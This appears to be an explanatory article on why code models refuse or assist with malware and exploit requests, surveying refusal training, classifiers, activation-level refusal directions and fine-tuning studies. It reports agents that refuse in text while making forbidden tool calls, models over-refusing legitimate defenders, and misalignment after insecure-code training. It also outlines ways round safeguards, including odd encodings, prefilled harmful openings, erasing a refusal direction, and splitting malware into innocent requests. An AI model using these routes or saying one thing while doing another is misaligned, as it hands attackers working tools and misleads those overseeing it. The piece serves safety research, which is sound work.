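# Refusals and real help: how code models respond to offensive cyber requests

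## What counts as a refusal and what counts as help

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or changes software, given a request in plain English or a half-finished file. Some code models are general-purpose chatbots that also program well, and others specialise in code. Developers train these models to decline some requests, including those for malware (software that damages, spies on or extorts its victims) and exploits (programs that use a flaw in other software to do something that software's owner never allowed). A refusal is a response that declines the request. The refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that the model refuses, and safety tests of code models usually report it as their main result.

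Somebody planning an attack cares about effective assistance, which is help that moves the requester closer to the goal, such as working code, whatever the model writes alongside it. A model that refuses 70% of requests may give effective assistance on more or less than the remaining 30%.

A code agent is a code model that can also read files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. Building one can require little extra software. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an off-the-shelf model plus a set of tools. The model can respond with either text or a tool call, which is a structured instruction that ordinary software then carries out. The difference matters a good deal for misuse because a chatbot's user still has to copy the code out, run it and work out why it crashed, while an agent can do all of this itself.

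### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with examples. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a polite refusal, mix these pairs with ordinary requests and good answers, and train the model to imitate the lot. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the objective as a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering benign requests)

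The loss is high when the model gives the example response a low probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which a training mix with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

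The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. *RISA* (2026) traces the full method to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose developers combined demonstrations, a reward model trained on human rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Developers also use adversarial training. They build jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should have withheld, and train the model to handle them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that this is done on almost all leading models, but they call it a cat-and-mouse game because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

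Training a model to refuse changes which responses are likely to follow which requests, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to write the code. Machine unlearning, a separate technique, aims to remove a dangerous ability entirely, though Bengio and colleagues say researchers have so far struggled to make it robust. A model that refuses to write a piece of malware may therefore still be able to write it, and whether it refuses depends a lot on which requests its training covered.

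A small change in wording can determine whether a model helps or refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same information about pyrotechnic firing circuits in two wordings. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording sounded slightly more like a plan. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, blame training that teaches the model to either answer or refuse based on apparent intent, and they consider this approach especially ill-suited to fields like cybersecurity.

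Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response instead of the decision to refuse. Each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that points to alternatives. This is probably a better way to treat an ambiguous security question, but it makes refusals harder to count because a partial answer is neither a refusal nor full help.

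### Refusals that come from somewhere else

A user can also get no answer even when the main model would give one, because many developers run a safety classifier alongside it. The classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests and responses and can block them. Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning its Claude models. In some products, when the classifier blocks a request or response, a less capable fallback model answers instead.

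The two kinds of refusal can look quite different to users. A model declines in conversation. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton instead got an error message from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a link to a form for security professionals and a suggestion to switch to another model. The form leads to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted users wider access, though Anthropic warns that even they may encounter both "model refusals and classifier blocks" on work it allows.

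The developer sets the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A deployed product's refusal rate can therefore rise or fall without any change to the model. A test on a downloaded model, which anyone can run without a classifier, measures only the model's own refusals.

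### Why security requests are hard to sort

Computers on a network receive traffic through numbered ports, and a port scanner tries them one after another and lists which ones respond. An administrator can run it on the company's own servers to find a service that somebody forgot to switch off, and an attacker can run the same program on somebody else's servers to find a way in. The two uses differ in who owns the machines and whether the owner gave permission, and neither fact appears in the code or, usually, in the request for it.

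Security people call such tools dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence, and most security work is dual-use. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can use automated vulnerability discovery to find a weakness, while defenders can use it to find and patch the weakness first. This makes it difficult for developers to draw lines between requests. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four bands: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Scanning publicly accessible systems falls in the low-risk dual-use band, where the company expects usage to lean towards defence, but its classifiers still block a large fraction of that band as part of the safety margin.

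In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose grading requests by how much of an attack the response would carry out. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, while checking it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to turn a finding into a working exploit. If the model also writes the exploit, it has done the main technical work, and if it then finds targets and runs the exploit against them, the human has almost nothing left to do. On this view, help comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no count of refusals doesn't measure.

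### What a refusal rate merges or misses

At least five things can happen when someone sends a security request to a code model.

| Outcome | Effect on the refusal rate | Help the requester gets |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses and gives nothing | Raises it | None |
| The model refuses in words but partly helps | Usually raises it | Some, occasionally all |
| The model answers with code that fails | Lowers it | Little or none |
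| The model answers with code that works | Lowers it | Effective assistance |
| The model refuses a legitimate user | Raises it, if the test includes such users | None, and a defender goes without |

Researchers often have to combine several of these into one number. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) separates hard refusals, soft refusals that deflect or explain, and degraded assistance, meaning generic guidance without the usable details. Its overall figure of 12.2% combines all three. All 2,390 prompts behind that figure came from students defending live systems in a sanctioned competition, so these were false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests. A test made up only of malicious prompts would miss them, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

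Agents refuse requests in words while carrying them out through tool calls often enough for researchers to measure it. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while its tool calls fetched and exported the protected data. Even when the instructions stressed safety, the researchers counted 219 cases where a model refused in text but also made a forbidden tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that some open-weight models make the tool call first and decline afterwards.

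Gupta and colleagues tested what models do when they refuse a request in chat and then get a matching request with tools switched on. Across five models, between 10% and 52% of the refused requests led to an unsafe tool call in the matching version. The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, not hacking.

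Publishing a refusal rate alongside a harm rate does not show how often a model refuses and does the harm in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of a model that refuses in 60% of runs and completes the harm in 80%, and they say the overlap might be close to zero. That is impossible, because the two rates add up to 140%, so at least 40% of runs must contain both. Their point does hold for rates of 40% and 50%, which could come from a model that never does the harm when it refuses or from one that does it every time it refuses.

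A user who is refused can ask again. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of real conversations, separately records cases where the model provides code after an initial refusal. A test that stops at the first reply would count the same conversations as refusals.

A model can also accept a request without giving real help. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, one of which, JAWS-Bench, checks whether the resulting code runs. With plain text prompts, agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, and 27% ran from start to finish. Even code that runs may not help, since it may not do what the user wanted.

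### Some arithmetic with invented numbers

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 malicious requests. The model refuses 70 and answers 30. Of the answers, 12 contain working code and 18 contain code that fails. The refusal rate is 70%, and the rate of effective assistance, counting only working code, is 12%.

Now invent a second model that refuses 85 of the same requests and answers 15, with working code every time. It has the better refusal rate, 85% against 70%, and it gives more effective assistance, 15% against 12%. The general relation is

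effective assistance = (1 − R) × w + R × h

where R is the refusal rate, w is the share of answers that work, and h is the share of refusals that come with useful help anyway. A refusal rate supplies R. A more capable model will tend to have a higher w, so it has to refuse more often just to keep its effective assistance where it was.

R is also less reliable than it looks because it depends on what the tester asked. Suppose the first model refuses 95% of knowledge requests, which ask it to explain a harmful technique in words, and 45% of code requests, which ask for software that would carry out the harmful act. With equal numbers of each, its refusal rate is 70%. The rate would be 85% if four fifths of the requests were for knowledge, and 55% if four fifths were for code. These numbers are invented, but real prompt sets mix the two kinds, and *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code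 Generation* (2026) argues that a refusal rate over such a mixture measures "an unknown construct".

Repeated attempts also raise a user's chance of getting an answer, and of getting working code. Suppose a model refuses each of three wordings of the same request 70% of the time, independently of the others. It refuses all three about 34% of the time (0.7³), so at least one wording gets an answer about 66% of the time. If each attempt has a 12% chance of producing working code, as in the first example, three independent attempts have a 32% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.88³).

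Independence is a simplifying assumption, because the same model handles all three wordings and whatever made it refuse one may well make it refuse the next. If it always treats the three alike, the chance of three refusals stays at 70%. If it always refuses at least two of the three wordings of each goal, the chance falls to 10%. A 70% refusal rate for each wording is consistent with any figure between these two.

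Campbell and colleagues found that refusals cluster. Of the prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered prompt. That should push the figure above 34%. On the other hand, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that some models change their behaviour when a prompt is slightly reworded, and a real attacker chooses the next wording after seeing how the last one failed. Developers can also close the account of someone who keeps trying, which the calculation leaves out.

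Studies will be most useful for judging how well a refusal rate predicts effective assistance if they record, for the same requests, both whether the model refused and what the requester ended up with.

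## Theories of why refusal training carries over poorly to code

At least four theories could explain why a model that declines to describe an attack may still write the program that carries it out. The first two are that its training covers too few kinds of request and that the training produces refusals that are too shallow. Developers could in principle fix both faults. The other two are that the request leaves out what the requester intends and what the code will later become part of. If these omissions account for most of the harmful help, developers will have to look beyond the single request.

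### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. For example, InstructGPT's training objective penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so safety had to compete with both.

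The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, while its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. It may therefore be able to handle kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested this on models that are now long outdated. When they put 32 harmful requests into an unusual text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 understood more of them, which made it less safe on this input. It gave harmful answers to 34%, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play version but failed on other kinds of input, as one would expect if safety training works mainly where it has examples. The researchers couldn't see either company's training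 data, so the evidence is indirect.

Mismatched generalisation predicts that a model whose safety examples are mostly prose questions will refuse knowledge requests more often than code requests involving the same harm. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished benchmark of thirteen coding models, in which this gap ran from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. This wide range suggests that the gap depends heavily on how developers train each model. But the competing-objectives theory also predicts a gap, because developers of coding models reward complete, working programs.

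Two experiments could help distinguish poor coverage from competing objectives. The first would add malicious code requests to the safety training and keep everything else the same. If the gap in refusals remains, poor coverage wasn't the main problem. The second would keep the safety examples fixed and put more weight on helpfulness. If refusals of malicious code requests don't fall, that counts against competing objectives.

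Training on malicious code requests may make a model refuse ordinary security work, but the results in *PurpCode* (2025), a paper on safety training for code, are somewhat reassuring. Its 32-billion-parameter model answered over 90% of harmless prompts appropriately and had fewer false refusals than OpenAI's o4-mini and the Qwen3 models it was compared with. One test set had 750 harmless requests that resemble malicious activity, and the other had 589 short coding requests, where an answer counted only if the code was also secure.

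Later work mostly supports the 2023 account without settling it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports more failures on inputs unlike the training examples. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, found that some specialist requests produce internal activity midway between that of harmless and harmful requests, where refusals become unreliable. The format of the answer may also matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) links multiple-choice answers to fewer refusals. A program is also an unusual answer format, though it may not have the same effect as a single letter. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-part account a hypothesis and the causes "insufficiently understood".

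Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone won't solve either problem and might make mismatched generalisation worse, because each new ability needs its own safety coverage. They argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model being protected. This poses a difficulty for developers who pair a large model with a small safety classifier, since the classifier may not be able to interpret everything the large model can.

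### Refusal as a narrow feature inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to properties of the text, such as its sentiment or language.

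Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

refusal direction = (average activations on harmful instructions) − (average activations on harmless instructions)

They then tested whether this direction caused refusals or merely accompanied them. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the researchers erased the part of the activations along the direction, refusals fell sharply. When they added the direction to harmless requests, the models refused those too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Other abilities barely changed. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, compared with 79.9% before.

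If refusal depends on one narrow signal, a malicious request written in ordinary programming vocabulary might not raise that signal enough to trigger a refusal. In that case, the malicious code requests that a model answers should score low along the refusal direction. The 2024 experiments used general collections of harmful instructions, so they don't show how code requests score.

Researchers have since found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, and whole regions in which every direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime and questions too vague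 to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but close to 0 for several pairs.

Yet turning up any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect: the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Treating refusal as a single direction oversimplified how models represent it but described fairly well how to change their behaviour.

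For code, a more useful finding is that models represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few formatting tokens later, just before the response, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

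Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction generally didn't. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes similar behavior in models trained on harmless reasoning problems, which played down the harm of malicious requests in their written reasoning and then complied.

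In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed a small set of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. This greatly reduced harmful answers and did limited damage to other abilities. Parameters they found using one type of harm also mattered for other types. This gives some reason to hope that safety training on prose could carry over to malicious code, if both rely on the same parameters.

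Developers may also be able to connect the harm signal to the refusal. *HARC* (2026) trains models to connect the harm and refusal directions, and reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than six other methods. For code, a stronger connection should produce more refusals if a request for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, already raises the harm signal. It wouldn't help if the model represents the request only as a routine one to read keyboard input, because the harm signal would be absent.

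### Refusal as a habit of the first few words

A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Starting its responses with a stock refusal phrase reduced that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

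Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models gave for each token of harmful answers. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

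*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training has this effect. The loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. If p is 0.05, the loss is about 3, and if p is 0.99, it is about 0.01. A base model already assigns high probability to the words that follow "I cannot" in a refusal, so training has very little to correct in those words.

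Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that after some point the model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Then the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the parameters would shift those probabilities, is below C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The limit on what training can change therefore approaches zero as ε does. But when they measured two Llama models, they treated probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. With ε at 0.5, the limit is C, which rules out very little. They acknowledge that their measurements support only a softer version of the theorem's assumption.

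Code comes closer to meeting that assumption. Lyu and colleagues name it as the standard example of text whose beginning nearly determines what follows. By extension, shallow safety training should matter more for code than for prose. A model completing a half-finished file also has no natural place to put a refusal. On this theory, refusals should be rarer in code completion than in chat, and models should seldom stop partway through a malicious program.

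*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues instead that training adjusts early tokens more strongly under any alignment method, because those tokens influence every later prediction. This should hold even for text that is hard to predict, whereas the explanation from Lyu and colleagues depends on the text being predictable. Comparing predictable and hard-to-predict text would help decide between the two explanations.

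Newer models still have shallow refusals. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10% once a harmful answer was 25 tokens long, including in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' activations at certain formatting tokens could still separate harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as normal in current models.

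Developers can train deeper refusals to some degree. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of responses that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In tests where a harmful answer was already 40 tokens long, the rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, with a small loss of general usefulness. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training becomes less effective with length, with a refusal rate of about 40% at 500 tokens.

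Newer methods also affect more than the opening words of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training examples in stages, and its models suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the model's own reasoning and reports a change that lasts through the whole response, with little effect on general tasks. If shallow training explains why models refuse words more than code, methods like these should narrow that gap as they make refusals deeper.

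### Intent that the request leaves out

Better training would have limits even if it made a model refuse every request it recognised as harmful. Suppose an administrator and an attacker ask for a port scanner in exactly the same words. If the model has no other information, training can change whether it answers, but it can't make the model answer one and refuse the other except by chance.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request and 20 of them are attackers. Refusing everyone stops the 20 attackers but also turns away 980 legitimate users. Refusing half at random stops about 10 attackers and turns away about 490 legitimate users. A more capable model faces the same choice, because the requests are identical.

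Linder and colleagues accept the premise and write that a user's intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone. But their framework takes into account that a request legitimate users almost never send is more likely to be malicious. The argument therefore holds strictly only when attackers and defenders send identical requests, and it gets weaker as their requests differ more. How much they differ in practice is an empirical question.

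If the argument holds, better models should still face a trade-off on dual-use work between helping attackers and refusing defenders. A system that could tell real attackers from real defenders who wanted the same tool, using only the text of their requests, would undermine it. Testing this requires knowing who sent the requests. In most prompt sets, the researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the intent is only a label they assigned. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes one set of 1,377 developer requests, none of which states a malicious intent for a model to detect.

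Hidden intent doesn't explain every failure on dual-use requests, though. *OpenSafeIntent* keeps the task fixed and changes the intent in the prompt, so the prompt contains the relevant information. Some models still failed to recognise that a prompt called for limits, and others failed to apply the limits when writing their answers. Training could fix both of these faults.

Yuan and colleagues report that, with their response-scoring method, GPT-5 was safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and its remaining failures were less severe. The method works well when defenders and attackers need different things, such as a patch for the defender and an exploit for the attacker. When both need the same script, a partial answer withholds the same details from both.

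A developer can treat the administrator and the attacker differently only with information from outside the request, such as a verified identity or proof that the machines' owner gave permission.

### Harmful programs made of harmless parts

Many programs need to list the files in a folder, compress them or upload them to another computer, so a programmer might ask for code to do any of these in ordinary work. Code that does all three steals a person's files when someone else runs it secretly on their machine.

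If a filter judges one request at a time and must allow any code that ordinary programmers need, it will allow every part of a harmful program built entirely from such code. More accurate judgements won't help, because each part is harmless on its own and the harm comes from the combination.

Linder and colleagues call this request segmentation and acknowledge that it limits their framework. They say grading prompts one at a time is necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to add controls that assess many requests together.

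The danger of splitting an attack into separate requests depends partly on whether every part can be innocent. File theft is easy to split this way, but other attacks need at least one component with few legitimate uses, such as a working exploit for a particular flaw, which a filter might catch. The danger also depends on the user's expertise. Someone who knows which parts to ask for and how to join them already has much of the necessary skill, so the model may save them time without teaching them much. A beginner without that knowledge probably gains less.

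The theory predicts that models will refuse requests for the parts of an attack about as rarely as they refuse ordinary programming requests, and that training them to refuse openly malicious requests will barely change this. The theory would be wrong if such training made models refuse these requests when they were part of an attack but still answer the same requests from ordinary programmers.

A developer who can link related requests has a better chance of seeing the combination by reviewing a whole conversation or account. Even then, the finished program's purpose may be unclear. Software that lists, compresses and uploads files is also a backup tool, so a reviewer with all the code may still need to know whose files they are and whether the owner agreed.

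Researchers could test which kind of explanation fits a particular failure by giving the model the same request along with its true purpose and the complete plan. If the model still writes the code, the training is at fault. If it now refuses, missing information is the more likely cause, although the model might just be reacting to hostile words in the description.

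## Training experiments: does better coding weaken refusals?

Developers often make a better code model by training an existing one further, which may change what it refuses. Researchers can test this by sending the model the same requests before and after the extra training. One hypothesis is that a more capable coder would give more harmful help because it is more useful to everyone, including attackers. The opposite hypothesis is that a more capable model understands requests better, so it should recognise more of the malicious ones and mistake fewer harmless ones for attacks.

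### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on harmless instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. They then used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that labels responses, to score the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, the share of answers scored 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Malware was one of the four request categories, out of eleven, where safety weakened most consistently.

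Those models are obsolete, but somewhat newer ones have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B substantially less safe, though fine-tuning on harmful data reduced safety more.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmless Python tasks. Afterwards, it gave unsafe answers to 46.4% of harmful requests. The figure was 66.0% when they fine-tuned it on maths problems instead, and 6.2% when they fine-tuned it to label film reviews as positive or negative.

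They then repeated the Python training with 500 safety examples kept in reserve. One method, A-GEM, checks each update to the model against those examples and removes any part that would make the model worse at them. It cut unsafe answers from 46.4% to 0.4%. The models trained with and without A-GEM both solved 20.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, so coding skill can't explain the difference. Alssum and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old behaviour while learning a new task.

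A model that solves a fifth of HumanEval is a very weak coder by current standards, and the harmful requests were general ones, so this doesn't show how strong coders would respond to malware requests. Protecting refusals can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In a harsher version of the experiment, where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, a method that replays safety examples during the Python training kept unsafe answers to 1.7%. But the model then refused 16.1% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 0.9% for the unprotected model.

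### Training on insecure code

Some coding data can make a model harmful in other areas, as well as making it forget. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money and calls to eradicate humanity.

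The code alone doesn't seem to cause this. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's prompt said it was for teaching or for testing a security scanner. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared how these two framings would change a model's parameters. Although the code was identical, the changes were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. The model apparently learns from the situation the prompt implies as well as from the code. Ordinary coding practice, where programmers ask for working code and get it, should therefore carry little of this particular risk.

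Giordani interprets the effect as a return to how the model behaved before its safety training. The version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on insecure code assigned a harmful reply about the same probability as the base model did, while the safety-trained version assigned it much less. If this interpretation is right, insecure-code training should also make a model refuse less.

Later measurements don't fit this very well. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Averaged over the datasets, each model's refusal rate changed by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points, even where other bad behaviour rose a lot. The models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions that researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment. But their rate of discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the largest possible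 increase, so a model that started at 20% would end at about 34%.

The two newest models changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The study didn't include GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the models in which Betley and colleagues found the strongest effects. It also trained each model only once on each dataset.

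The study also can't show whether training on insecure code makes a model more willing to write malware, because Domingues and colleagues removed malware requests from the test for these models. They wanted to measure behaviour far from the training subject.

### PurpCode: teaching a model to reason about safety rules

*PurpCode* took the opposite approach and trained a model on coding and cyber safety together. The University of Illinois team started with Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose open model, and trained it in two stages.

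In the first stage, rule learning, the team gives the model a request and written rules that explain how to analyse the user's intent, which kinds of help to give or withhold, and which security flaws the requested code might have. The model writes eight responses, each with a safety analysis followed by an answer. If the request is for code that loads a settings file, for example, the model should mention the danger of unchecked input in its analysis and choose the safer of two loading functions. A code analyser checks the responses for security flaws, test cases check whether ordinary code works, and an LLM judge checks for help with attacks. The team then fine-tunes the model on one response that passes, replacing the detailed rules with a short safety reminder so that the model has to learn to recall the rules itself.

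The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of prompts, with about 86,000 on safety and 57,000 ordinary coding tasks and security questions. A response gets a reward of 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. Secure-coding tasks are scored differently because the model learned that it could avoid flaws by writing no code. On these tasks, secure code gets 1, a refusal gets 0.8 and insecure code gets 0.

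This leaves some incentive to refuse. If the model has a probability p of writing secure code, its average reward is p for trying and 0.8 for refusing, so trying is better only when p is above 0.8. The ordinary coding tasks discourage refusing, because a refusal there gets no reward.

*PurpCode* reports that the finished 32-billion-parameter model wrote secure code for 80.8% of the prompts in one test, compared with 72.3% for the next best model. The model also responded safely to 99.2% of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, close to o4-mini (99.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (99.7%). The requests came from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for language models.

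It failed on 7.3% of the 750 harmless prompts from CyberSecEval, compared with 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the 589 harmless prompts from XSCode, which the team built, it failed on 6.5%, compared with 15.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. The XSCode failures include answers with insecure code as well as refusals.

The team also trained a 14-billion-parameter model and compared it with versions of the same starting model trained with SafeCoder and ProSec, two earlier methods for teaching secure coding.

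| 14B model | Coding problems solved (HumanEval+) | Safe responses to malicious requests | Harmless CyberSecEval prompts answered | XSCode prompts answered securely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.9% | 99.1% | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| SafeCoder | 48.8% | 99.5% | 26.3% | 51.1% |
| ProSec | 82.3% | 82.5% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| PurpCode, rule learning only | 81.1% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| PurpCode, both stages | 82.4% | 96.2% | 97.9% | 97.3% |

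ProSec offers some of the best evidence for the first hypothesis. It made the model a slightly better coder, and unsafe responses to malicious requests rose from 0.9% to 17.5%. This increase probably came from how ProSec trained the model, because PurpCode reached the same coding score with 3.8% unsafe responses. The ProSec-trained model also did no worse than the starting model on a second set of malicious prompts, written by university teams who were trying to break PurpCode.

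PurpCode's own rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.9% to 3.8%, which the team attributes to randomness. An increase of about 29 unsafe responses in 1,000 is large for chance variation between prompts, so chance variation between training runs is more plausible. A second reinforcement learning run, which selected prompts differently, gave 99.2% safe responses.

These results show that a model can keep its refusals while learning to write safer code and answer more legitimate security requests. They don't show that training made the model better at recognizing malicious requests, because the starting model already handled nearly all of them. PurpCode also didn't make the model much better at coding, since its score rose by 2.5 points on HumanEval+ but fell by 2.1 on another coding test.

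Other safety training has had much worse side effects. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. False refusals rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one and to 36.4% with the other, STAR-1, which relies on imitating examples. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced more refusals of harmful requests and better reasoning than STAR-1 did. This fits PurpCode's results, where most of the improvement on XSCode came in the second stage.

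### Turning reasoning on and off

Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer. Researchers can switch it on to make a model think more about a request without retraining it. If capability helps a model recognise attackers, switching it on should make the model refuse more malicious requests without refusing more legitimate ones.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for the technology company Cisco and found a large effect from turning reasoning on. They report that attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and 43.47% of the time with it on. The test covered harmful content in general, and Grok was the only model they tested in both modes.

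Elsewhere the effects are smaller and inconsistent. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and the share of requests they declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning mainly changed the wording of refusals. The share of refusals that came without any explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%.

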